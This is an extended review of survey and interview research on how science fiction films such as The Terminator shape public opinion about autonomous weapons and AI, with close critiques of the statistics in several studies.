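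In 2012 Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, set out the arguments in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* Campaigners feared that the weapons could not judge a situation well enough to obey the laws of war, that they would make wars more common, and that nobody would be held responsible for their mistakes. Many also thought it wrong in itself for a machine to decide that a person should die. Critics replied that nobody could know whether the weapons would do harm until armies had used them, and that they might save soldiers' lives and even reduce war crimes.

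Public opinion has an unusual legal role in this debate. The Martens clause of the Hague Conventions on the laws of war covers situations the drafters did not foresee and appeals to "the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch therefore argued that governments should take notice if many people find killing by machine shocking. That argument would be much weaker if people were shocked because of films they had seen.

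### A fear borrowed from films?

Gregory McNeal, a critic of the campaign against autonomous weapons, accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics" in *Forbes* shortly before the campaign's launch and said the killer robots meme was central to them. The writer Joshua Foust, another critic, traced the concern about these weapons to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Battlestar Galactica*, which he thought had taught Americans that machines able to act without people would be humanity's downfall.

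Carpenter answered Foust in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She listed armed machines that audiences love, including Data, R2-D2 and the reprogrammed Terminator of the second film, who looks just like the villain of the first. Since Hollywood offers both friendly and hostile machines, she was interested in why only the uprising had become the standard image. She guessed that people were already worried about the ethics of autonomous weapons and chose the image that fitted their worry.

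One reader objected that the good killer robots are often good only because they kill bad ones. The objection is fair for *Terminator 2*, and audiences may also remember the villains better. But Carpenter's guess is as plausible as the usual account of films and fear, which it reverses.

The campaigners did use films. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events. Her sources include a piece on the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Advocates told her they had chosen the label "killer robots" mainly to interest journalists.

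The image also appears on the other side of the debate. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asking how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people do, even if the decisions are bad. Campaigners use the Terminator to argue that nobody should build such weapons, whereas Work's question suggests that America may have to prepare for competitors that do.

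### Two names for the same weapon

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the critics' claim in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They published it in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a political science site. If the critics were right, both the label "killer robots" and a reminder of the films should increase opposition to the weapons.

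To test the label's effect, they varied the wording. Carpenter had described the same kind of comparison in a 2013 Duck of Minerva post about a YouGov survey, also of 1,000 Americans and probably the same one. In that survey, half the respondents answered a question about the weapons in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question asked about support for a ban, and described the campaign either as one against "fully autonomous weapons" or as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

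Young and Carpenter tested the reminder by varying the order of the questions, a form of priming. They asked everyone which films and franchises they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample got the list before the questions about weapons and half got it afterwards.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The wording still made no difference after Young and Carpenter adjusted for other possible influences on the answers. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Seeing the film list first strengthened this link, but only among the most devoted viewers.

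In 2013, some 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, while 26% were in favour and most of the rest were unsure. The survey also found that 53% supported the campaign for a ban. Carpenter read about 500 of the respondents' written explanations, and the most common objection was that a machine cannot match human judgement in a complicated situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy and the risk of error. Supporters of the weapons mostly wanted to protect American troops.

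Carpenter also reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, but this result may not be reliable. Only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include about five.

### Do people object to the weapons themselves?

Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who dislike the weapons have legitimate fears about them, and that neither campaign language nor killer-robot films explain the opposition. The result is strong evidence against McNeal's argument. If the label worked as a scare tactic, people who read it should have been noticeably more hostile than people who read military jargon.

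They could still have been slightly more hostile. With 500 people in each half, a difference has to reach about six percentage points to be unlikely to result from chance, and the survey would reliably detect only a gap of about nine points or more. The wordings in the first pair were also similar. Carpenter in one place describes them as "lethal robots" and "robotic weapons", and a phrase like "robotic weapons" may already make people think of films.

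A bigger problem, as with the *Robot and Frank* experiment, is that nearly everyone in both halves of the sample had grown up with such films. The null result is therefore evidence about the effect of the campaign's language, but much weaker evidence about the effect of forty years of cinema.

The written explanations have a similar weakness. Few people mentioned science fiction, although one who was unsure wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life". But people often don't know where they got an opinion. A man who learnt from a film at the age of twelve that machines feel no pity would probably give that as his reason without mentioning the film, and a researcher would classify his answer under empathy. The belief may still be true, and an objection to a weapon can be sound whatever first suggested it.

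Self-selection could explain why heavy viewers were more hostile in general, although their hostility is surprising because other surveys have found that science fiction viewers favour AI. But Young and Carpenter assigned the question order at random, so the stronger opposition among heavy viewers who saw the list first looks more like a real effect of the reminder. The group may have been too small to confirm this. If 150 of the 1,000 people were heavy viewers, for example, each half would contain only 75, and a gap of up to about 16 points could be chance.

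### Opposition that depends on the circumstances

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, accepts that Americans oppose autonomous weapons in the abstract, but reports in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when a question presents the weapons as more necessary. If most people objected on principle, their answers should not change much with the circumstances.

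Carpenter had already criticised Horowitz's study in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), objecting that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She argued that he would have objected if she had primed people with stories of weapons that turned on their masters. She thinks the plainest question best measures what the public believes. Her criticism is reasonable if the aim is to measure the public conscience, but Horowitz was mostly asking how opinion would respond once politicians started making their case, which they wouldn't do in neutral terms. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most such experiments use only American respondents and many describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval.

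Horowitz's result leaves more room for films to influence opinion than Young and Carpenter's conclusion does. So does *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an American survey experiment in which attitudes depended on how error-prone people thought the weapons were, a belief that films could shape. In a famous scene from *RoboCop*, a police robot being demonstrated to a company's directors orders a man to drop his gun and shoots him after he has dropped it. Someone who remembers the scene might tell a pollster that machines make mistakes and mean it as an objection to the weapon itself.

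### How often the Terminator appears in the press

Some people who complain about Terminator images are themselves trying to warn the public about AI. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. She said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She thinks the picture makes people imagine a scheming machine, when actual AI systems have no malice. The institute was trying to explain a danger that does not depend on malice, much like the one in *Colossus*.

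Obozintsev (2018) counted references to fictional AI in general news about AI for *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware. The sample contained 64 stories published between 2007 and 2017 by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN, all with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Only nine referred to fictional AI, with four mentions of the *Terminator* films. Two thirds of the stories presented AI as social progress, while a third presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology that could escape control and cause disaster.

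The two accounts are compatible, since the Terminator may be rare in AI news as a whole and still be the usual picture beside a warning. Obozintsev found that *Terminator* references typically came up in articles about autonomous weapons, whereas HAL appeared in articles about machines that sound or think like people. Javorsky was talking about coverage of an organisation focused on AI risk, where editors would be most likely to use an image of the Terminator's skeleton. Her complaint also covers photographs, while the thesis counted words.

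### Students and the Pandora's box

Obozintsev also tested whether an alarming article changes opinions. In March 2018, 176 students read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as that an insurer might raise a customer's fees after detecting signs of depression, or that an employer might give bored staff more work. A third version contained both sets of passages and a fourth contained neither.

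The alarming version did not make students more worried or afraid, or change their views on whether AI was safe or good for society. The only significant result was that the version with both benefits and dangers left students more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that an article that admits the dangers seems more honest about the benefits. That may be so, but the thesis reports 36 tests, three on each of twelve measures. About two should look significant by chance alone, and only one did.

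When asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, most of the students described a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Their answers included "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies", although none of the articles was about anything like that. Obozintsev thinks the association may be so ingrained that one more alarming article does not strengthen it. If so, this would also help explain why the phrase "killer robots" had so little effect on Young and Carpenter's sample.

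But these students were mostly young white women on communication courses, and thinking of the Terminator is not the same as fearing AI. A student asked for an association may give the most vivid one and still be comfortable using Siri.

### Skynet beside a warning

Paul Brewer, who supervised the thesis, and his colleagues later tested the pictures themselves on a much larger sample of 1,936 American adults, whom they questioned in March 2020 (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*). Everyone read a short definition of AI. A random quarter then read that some people expect AI to improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a quarter read that some expect it to bring many dangers and perhaps the end of humanity, a quarter read both, and a quarter read neither.

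The researchers also randomly assigned the pictures. One group saw an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo, another saw two friendly household robots, and a third saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. A fourth group saw no pictures. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the most support for AI.

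The text had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. People who read neither averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group. The pictures, including those of the Terminator, had no significant effect by themselves on whether people wanted to restrict AI.

Support did depend on the combination of text and pictures. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the alarming sentence and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the Echo and Siri. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI may need text to understand what a picture implies.

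The gap of about half a point is less impressive than it seems, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group, the top and bottom groups would typically have differed by about 0.3 of a point even if the text and pictures had no effect. The overall test of the combination is more reliable. A result that strong would occur by chance about once in a hundred times, but the combination accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

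This partly backs Javorsky's complaint, because a warning about AI beside a picture of the Terminator is the pairing that lowered support for AI most. The same picture beside a cheerful article would probably do little harm. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after participants read one sentence and glanced at a picture, so priming could explain the whole effect. Its questions were also about AI in general, and someone could support AI research while wanting a ban on autonomous weapons.

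### Opinion and the treaty talks in 2026

Autonomous weapons are much less hypothetical than they were in 2013. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points to the autonomous drones in Ukraine, reports that AI helped choose targets for American air strikes on Iran in 2026, and a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. People can now form a picture of such weapons from the news.

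In January 2026 the three researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, without calling any of them killer robots. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved, but only in the United Kingdom did its average rating (3.89) fall below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale. Describing the system as defensive may have raised its ratings.

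People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less likely to support this system, as Young and Carpenter would expect. But the belief that AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly as that principle predicted opposition. If the link is causal, a film could affect opinion about weapons without showing any weapons, by changing whether viewers think AI benefits society.

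The researchers also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be more opposed to its military use, but they were less opposed. The researchers suggest that some people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before an enemy does, a worry similar to the one in Robert Work's question about Terminators. If so, a frightening film could increase support for the weapons that campaigners want to ban.

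Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms, where a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group working on possible terms was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

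## Surveys of people who watch science fiction

Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Surveys about AI in general have had mixed results. In some, science fiction viewers are slightly more afraid of AI than other people, and in others they are more enthusiastic about it. Most of these links are small, and most of the surveys measured viewing and opinion only once, so self-selection could explain a link in either direction.

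### Fear of robots in 2015

The main evidence that viewers are more afraid comes from the annual Chapman Survey of American Fears, which a nationally representative sample of 1,541 adults completed in May 2015. Four items concerned machines: robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing people at work, "artificial intelligence", and people trusting AI to do work. Respondents rated each from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The average was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid", and an analysis that grouped people with similar answers put about 26% in the groups that were afraid or very afraid.

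People who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid. The correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If a pollster divided the sample into heavier and lighter viewers, and also into more and less fearful halves, about 52% of the heavier viewers would be in the more fearful half, compared with about 48% of the lighter viewers.

The link between viewing and fear remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, education, income and employment, but viewing then accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in fear. Education was correlated with fear about twice as strongly as viewing was, in the opposite direction, and fear of loneliness about four times as strongly. A sample of 1,500 is large enough to detect a link as small as this one, which makes hardly any practical difference.

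The viewing question also covered films and television related to "science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires, and zombies", so a person who watched only vampire dramas could get the top score. This may have hidden a stronger link among people who watch films about robots. It may also have produced a link unrelated to robots, if people who like horror are more willing to say they are afraid. Half of the fear score was about work, which killer-robot films rarely mention.

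### Support for AI in 2020

Brewer's team asked about science fiction viewing in its March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults, which also tested pictures of Skynet and Siri. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reported that 67% of frequent viewers of science fiction favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Brewer called the result "particularly fascinating", given how often science fiction films portray AI negatively.

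This is the source of the claim that science fiction fans like AI more than other people do. However, the gap of 12 percentage points isn't adjusted for other differences between fans and non-fans, and it almost disappears in the team's later academic paper. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used the same 0-to-4 support score as the picture experiment and adjusted for age, sex, education, income, party, religious attendance, deference to scientists, reliance on technology and other factors. After these adjustments, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored only about 0.12 points higher than those who watched it least, a difference that could be due to chance. The equivalent gap for following technology news was 0.33 points.

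The researchers also adjusted for how often people followed technology news and talked about technology. If growing up on science fiction leads people to do either, this adjustment may have removed some of its real influence from the results.

The team's second round of interviews is stronger evidence than any single survey of viewers. In September and October 2020, the team interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. Among people who had held the same opinion in March, the most frequent viewers were now only 0.06 of a point more supportive than the least frequent. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 lower to about 0.2 higher, so a large effect over those months is unlikely. But any effect of films watched before March 2020 would already have shown in their first answers.

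Brewer and colleagues did find that viewing mattered in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, frequent science fiction viewers scored 2.89 and those who hardly watched any scored 2.30. Among people who hardly followed such news, the two groups scored about the same. By contrast, frequent viewers who talked about technology nearly every day scored lower (1.77) than frequent viewers who rarely did (2.65).

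The researchers suggest that news coverage of AI, which was mostly positive, supported the friendly portrayals and made the menacing ones seem exaggerated. They also suggest that people talked more about the menacing portrayals because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not record what anyone talked about. The predicted scores also seem to describe unusual people. A score of 1.77 fits the published equation only for somebody who watches science fiction and talks about technology nearly every day but hardly ever follows news about it. By the same equation, a person who does all three nearly every day scores only about 0.1 higher than a person who does none of them. Together, the combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in opinion.

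The team also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About one in ten mentioned fiction, including 35 people who named the *Terminator* films or Skynet and five who named *Star Trek*. Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention a fictional machine, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger or as a source of progress. People who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as people who didn't.

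*The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were among those more supportive of using AI in agriculture, a use that films have rarely shown. This result resembles the raw 2020 figures.

### Copied minds and habitable planets

In February 2024, Brewer's team asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that exist only in stories and proposals, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live on it). Respondents rated how far they supported developing each, again on a scale from 0 to 4, and how likely they thought people were to achieve it.

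Average support was 1.72 for mind uploading and 2.28 for terraforming. After adjustment for factors such as age, sex, education and interest in science news, the most frequent viewers of science fiction scored about 0.9 points higher than the least frequent on mind uploading and about 0.5 points higher on terraforming. These gaps are several times larger than the 2020 gap for AI.

The result for mind uploading is surprising because the screen versions are often horrible, as in "White Christmas", the *Black Mirror* episode that Brandt showed to students. Viewers have seen a happy version too, in "San Junipero", another episode, which reunites two dead lovers as copies in a simulated town. A frightening story may still make a technology seem exciting or possible. But a taste for outlandish ideas could also lead a person both to watch such stories and to support such projects, without the stories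 having any effect. The researchers thought few people would have views on mind uploading strong enough to decide what they watch. They are probably right, but a general taste for outlandish ideas is much more common than a firm opinion about mind uploading.

The team tried to test narrative transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. Immersion accounted for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but hardly any of the link between viewing and support for mind uploading. The researchers did not ask people who rarely watched science fiction about immersion, and instead gave them a score of zero. The immersion score therefore partly repeats the viewing score, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of immersion from that of watching often.

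### How audiences rate the films

Researchers usually decide for themselves whether a film is friendly or hostile to AI, as Noessel did. Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin instead asked the audience, in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, chosen to match the census on age, education and gender. Respondents rated the portrayal of AI in fifteen films, series and games as positive, negative or mixed, and separately as realistic or unrealistic. They could also say they were unsure.

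| | Positive | Negative | A mix of both | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | 45.7% | 9.0% | 34.2% | 41.7% |
| *Star Wars* | 32.9% | 4.9% | 51.4% | 33.3% |
| *Star Trek* | 30.6% | 6.9% | 49.7% | 36.6% |
| *Her* | 28.7% | 14.3% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| *Black Mirror* | 26.4% | 26.0% | 40.2% | 56.9% |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 20.9% | 19.0% | 45.5% | 43.8% |
| *The Matrix* | 18.2% | 24.6% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
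| *The Terminator* | 16.1% | 34.7% | 39.8% | 35.1% |

*Star Trek* is near the top and *The Terminator* at the bottom, roughly as a critic would expect. But "a mix of both" was the most common answer for every title in the table except *WALL-E*, and only about a third of people chose "negative" even for *The Terminator*. Slightly more people called the portrayal in *2001* positive than negative, although HAL kills four of the five crew members. Some respondents may have known the film only by reputation, or remembered HAL's voice and abilities better than the murders.

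These ratings are hard to reconcile with any theory that dystopian films simply pass their message on to the audience. Classifying *The Terminator* as purely negative would not match what most of these respondents reported. Classifying *Star Trek* as purely positive would also be inaccurate, since half of the respondents saw a mixture there too, and the series does include dangerous computers such as Landru and M-5.

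When asked which images they associated with AI on screen, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Because people could choose several images, many probably had both in mind.

### Entertainment as a source of information

Nader and colleagues also asked where people got their information about AI. News was the answer of 572 people, and entertainment of 560. People who relied on entertainment were not significantly more likely to think that AI could take over the world, though they should be if films spread the fear of an uprising.

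People who relied on science fiction were more likely than others to think that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, with odds about 1.4 times as high in both cases. People who relied on news were also more likely to hold those beliefs, by a similar or slightly larger margin. Many respondents used several sources, so the results may only mean that people who pay attention to AI in any form learn more about what it might do.

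The researchers had earlier shown clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to small discussion groups of students and staff. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person imagined an AI, brilliant in one respect and stupid in another, that wrecked the world by accident. This fear is closer to the one in *Colossus* than to the one in *The Terminator*.

### Checking the link between realism and a takeover

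Nader and colleagues reported that people who thought entertainment media represent AI realistically did fear a takeover more. The paper gives enough figures to check this by hand.

| | Thought AI could take over the world | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found screen AI realistic | 108 | 347 | 455 |
| Did not find it realistic | 33 | 142 | 175 |
| Total | 141 | 489 | 630 |

Among people who found screen AI realistic, 24% believed that AI could take over, compared with 19% of those who did not find it realistic. The odds of believing in a takeover are the number who believed it divided by the number who didn't, which is 108 ÷ 347, or 0.31, for the first group and 33 ÷ 142, or 0.23, for the second. The ratio of these odds is 1.34, which the paper rounds to 1.3.

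A chi-square test shows whether a gap of that size could easily be chance. Of the 630 people, 141 (22.4%) believed in a takeover. If realism made no difference, the expected number of believers would be 101.8 in the first group and 39.2 in the second. The actual numbers each differ from these by 6.2, which gives a chi-square value of 1.73, below the 3.84 needed to pass the usual test of significance.

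A total of 1.73 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The p-value printed in the paper is 0.005, or one time in 200.

One possible explanation is that the printed p-value comes from a test that included people missing from the table. The table covers 630 of the 1,222 respondents, and the other 592 apparently neither agreed nor disagreed that screen AI is realistic. Across the whole survey, 228 people thought that AI could take over the world, so 87 of them must be in this middle group, or 15% of it. A test on all three groups gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is highly significant but doesn't match the printed figure either. The explanation also doesn't fit the rest of the table. For the belief that AI can carry out surveillance, a test on three groups would give about 0.000001, while the simple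 four-cell test gives about 0.002, close to the printed 0.003.

The printed figure may be a mistake. The abstract gives the significance threshold as 0.5, which must mean 0.05, and the methods section rules out chi-square tests on questions that allowed several answers, although this question was one of them. Either way, the published table does not support the claim that people who find screen AI realistic are more likely to expect a takeover. Among all 1,222 people, the clearest difference is between those who found screen AI realistic and those with no opinion on its realism, who may have thought less about AI.

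Other results in the table are much stronger. Among people who took a side on both questions, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about its future, compared with 64% of those who didn't. They were also more likely to think they could have a relationship with an AI (42% compared with 15%). The paper describes this as "nearly 4 times more likely", but that is the ratio of the odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 2.7. The optimism is less strange given that people rated *Black Mirror* and *Her* as the most realistic and *The Terminator* as much less so.

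These surveys don't show which belief came first. A man who thinks he could fall in love with a machine will probably find *Her* realistic, but he may have held that belief before he saw the film.

### Remembering the villains

A survey that measures only how much science fiction people watch can't distinguish the influence of R2-D2 from that of the Terminator. In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) separated positive characters from negative ones. They asked 433 adults, recruited mostly through Facebook groups and other websites, which of sixteen films and series they had seen and which of 25 robot characters they remembered. Respondents also rated how negative or positive each character was. Nine characters were rated negative, including HAL, Ultron and the Terminators, and eight were rated positive, including Data, WALL-E and R2-D2.

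People who remembered more of the bad robots were more likely to expect robots to become a threat. Each extra bad robot they remembered was associated with a rise of about 0.08 on a five-point scale, so somebody who remembered all nine would score about 0.7 higher than somebody who remembered none. Remembering good robots was not significantly related to this expectation. Together, all the measures of experience with robots, real and fictional, explained about 5% of the variation between people. This is a small share, but more than ten times what viewing explained in the 2015 fear survey.

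However, remembering bad robots did not predict general anxiety about humanlike robots, which Horstmann and Krämer measured with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." The best predictor of this anxiety was enthusiasm for technology, and enthusiasts were less anxious. Viewers can apparently expect a robot uprising some day without being anxious about robots in general.

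This is the best evidence among the surveys that villains matter, but it has three weaknesses. The researchers based the questions about future threats on common film plots, with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans." These statements may seem more plausible to people who already know the plots. Worried people may also remember villains better, in which case the fear came first. Finally, everyone answered the film questions, which included rating HAL and Ultron, before the questions about threats. Priming could therefore account for some of the result, as it may have among the most devoted viewers in Young and Carpenter's survey.

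The sample was also young, well educated and 71% female. The researchers first tried a more ambitious statistical model of what causes fear of robots, but dropped it because it did not fit the data.

### Asking people whether films influenced them

For *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 computer science and humanities students at the Central University of Jammu in India. Of these, 67.5% said that science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. The students were hopeful about AI in healthcare and automation, but deeply concerned about misuse and loss of control.

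This is weak evidence that films changed the students' views. As in Young and Carpenter's survey, people may not know where their opinions came from, and a question that names films makes them more likely to credit films. A student who has seen *The Matrix* and worries about AI can easily blame the film for a worry that came from a lecturer or a newspaper. The figure also doesn't show the direction of any effect, since the same films might have made one student hopeful and another afraid. As with Kumar and Rukmini's engineering students, nobody knows what these students thought before they saw the films.

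Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people online in eight countries in July 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. Films and television shows were the third most common source of information about AI, reported by 40% of respondents, after social media (45%) and television reports (42%). Some respondents treated the stories as evidence. One American wondered whether nobody watched science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian marvelled at AI's potential but worried that it might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

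These remarks show that people use films when they explain their views. But films may not have shaped those views, since the people in the Texas survey who named entertainment as a source were no more convinced of a takeover than the other respondents.

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Many people both fear AI and support it. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, the Delaware researchers' report on their March 2020 survey, found that most Americans supported developing AI, while more than half worried that it might eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A science fiction fan could easily be above average in both fear and support, so the 2015 researchers, who asked about fear, and Brewer's team, which asked about support, could both be right about the same person.

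Robots and weapons also bring different things to mind than "artificial intelligence" does. Heavy viewers were more hostile when asked about armed machines, a subject close to the plot of *The Terminator*. On funding AI research, which is unlike the plot of any film, the link between viewing and attitudes was close to zero. This suggests that films matter most when the question resembles a scene people have watched. But the pattern rests on only a few surveys, and mind uploading does not fit it. Fans are more in favor of uploading than other people are, although they have watched it go badly wrong in fiction.

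The samples differ too. The 2015 and 2020 surveys used panels that represent American adults, whereas Horstmann and Krämer's volunteers were mostly young Europeans. Kelley and colleagues found that, among people who had heard of AI, 51% in India thought it would be mostly good for society, compared with 21% in the United States and 18% in France. They note that Indian panels tend to give answers that please the pollster. The gap is still far larger than any between American viewers and non-viewers, so comparing Indian students with German Facebook users would reveal very little about the effect of films.

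The difference between the fearful viewers of 2015 and the favourable ones of 2020 may also partly reflect the spread of voice assistants. Few people had a smart speaker at home in 2015. By March 2020, almost half of Americans used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, according to the University of Delaware, and 63% of users supported developing AI, compared with 51% of non-users. Science fiction fans may have taken up these products early and judged AI partly by them.

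No one has asked comparable samples the same questions about viewing and AI in both 2015 and 2020, so this remains a guess. Americans' opinions have also changed since then. *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in June 2025 half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The 12-point gap between fans and non-viewers dates from before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used an AI that could hold a conversation, and may no longer exist.

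## Interviews and polls before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of science fiction viewers measure how much people watch, but not how they draw on the films when they think about AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied this by interviewing students in Budapest for up to an hour each, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, on 30 November 2022, so the interviews give a rough idea of how an AI that anyone could use changed the way people talked about the subject.

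### Sixty students and two futures

The students were aged 19 to 23. Vicsek and Pinter excluded anyone studying science or engineering or working in IT, because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. Each student imagined a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and in a separate part of the interview said what they actually expected. Separating these questions was sensible, because people can describe a robot war in detail without believing it will happen.

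Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, and many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third gave a title instead of a description and assumed the interviewer would know the plot. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

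Some students cited films they had never watched. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes. Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers may therefore miss the films' influence. If non-viewers know the Terminator almost as well as viewers do, the two groups would give similar answers even if the films had a large effect on everybody.

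The descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. Students hoped for better healthcare and safer countries, or for robots that would do the washing-up. The main theme was what Cave and Dihal call the hope of ease. More than half of the 60 said the bad future was easier to describe, and fewer said the good one was. Some of these may have been expressing a wish, since one said he found the good future easier because he wanted it to happen.

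Only a few students used films to describe a good future, and the films were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. These are odd examples of a good future. In *Elysium* (2013), the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any disease, while everyone else struggles on a ruined Earth. Vicsek and Pinter noticed that students sometimes drew on the pleasant part of a film, before the trouble starts. *Star Trek* was not on this list, although it may be less familiar to Hungarians of that age.

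### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter call the contrast between these detailed bad futures and vague good ones the imagination gap. It concerns what people can imagine, which may be quite different from what they expect.

Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Students typically thought the films exaggerate a real problem. They usually placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, but thought a moderately good future, with robots helping around the house, was achievable. A student could therefore picture a robot war more vividly than a comfortable life and still expect the comfortable life.

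Vicsek and Pinter blame the shortage of hopeful stories. Some students agreed, and one pointed out that a future where everyone is happy has less drama. Another estimated that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control, although Stat Significant counted AI characters and found that only about half are villains. But people may find any disaster easier to describe than contentment, whether or not they have seen it in a film. Researchers could test this by asking the same students to describe good and bad futures for a technology that rarely appears in films, to see whether the gap shrinks. Genetically modified crops would be a good choice, because an older British study recorded how people talk about them.

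### Frankenstein as shorthand

*Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) describes 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, cloning and stem cell research, and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). Together, the participants named more than 40 relevant books and films.

They often used the titles as shorthand. "Frankenstein" could stand for scientists who are arrogant or tamper with nature, and speakers who used the word were not necessarily thinking about the novel. People also used fiction to mock fears. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it suggested monster carrots chasing people down the street. Counting references to Frankenstein as signs of fear would have misclassified her.

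The participants worried least about nanotechnology, although science fiction was often the first thing they remembered about it and sometimes the only thing. They worried most about modified crops, for which they could think of almost no fiction. When pressed, they suggested *The Day of the Triffids* and "Jack and the Beanstalk". They objected to the crops because of the power of large companies, the risk to food and the countryside, and the lack of public consultation. Three technologies are too few to establish a pattern, and people may worry more about something they eat. Even so, the result does not fit well with the idea that fiction is the main source of public resistance to new technology.

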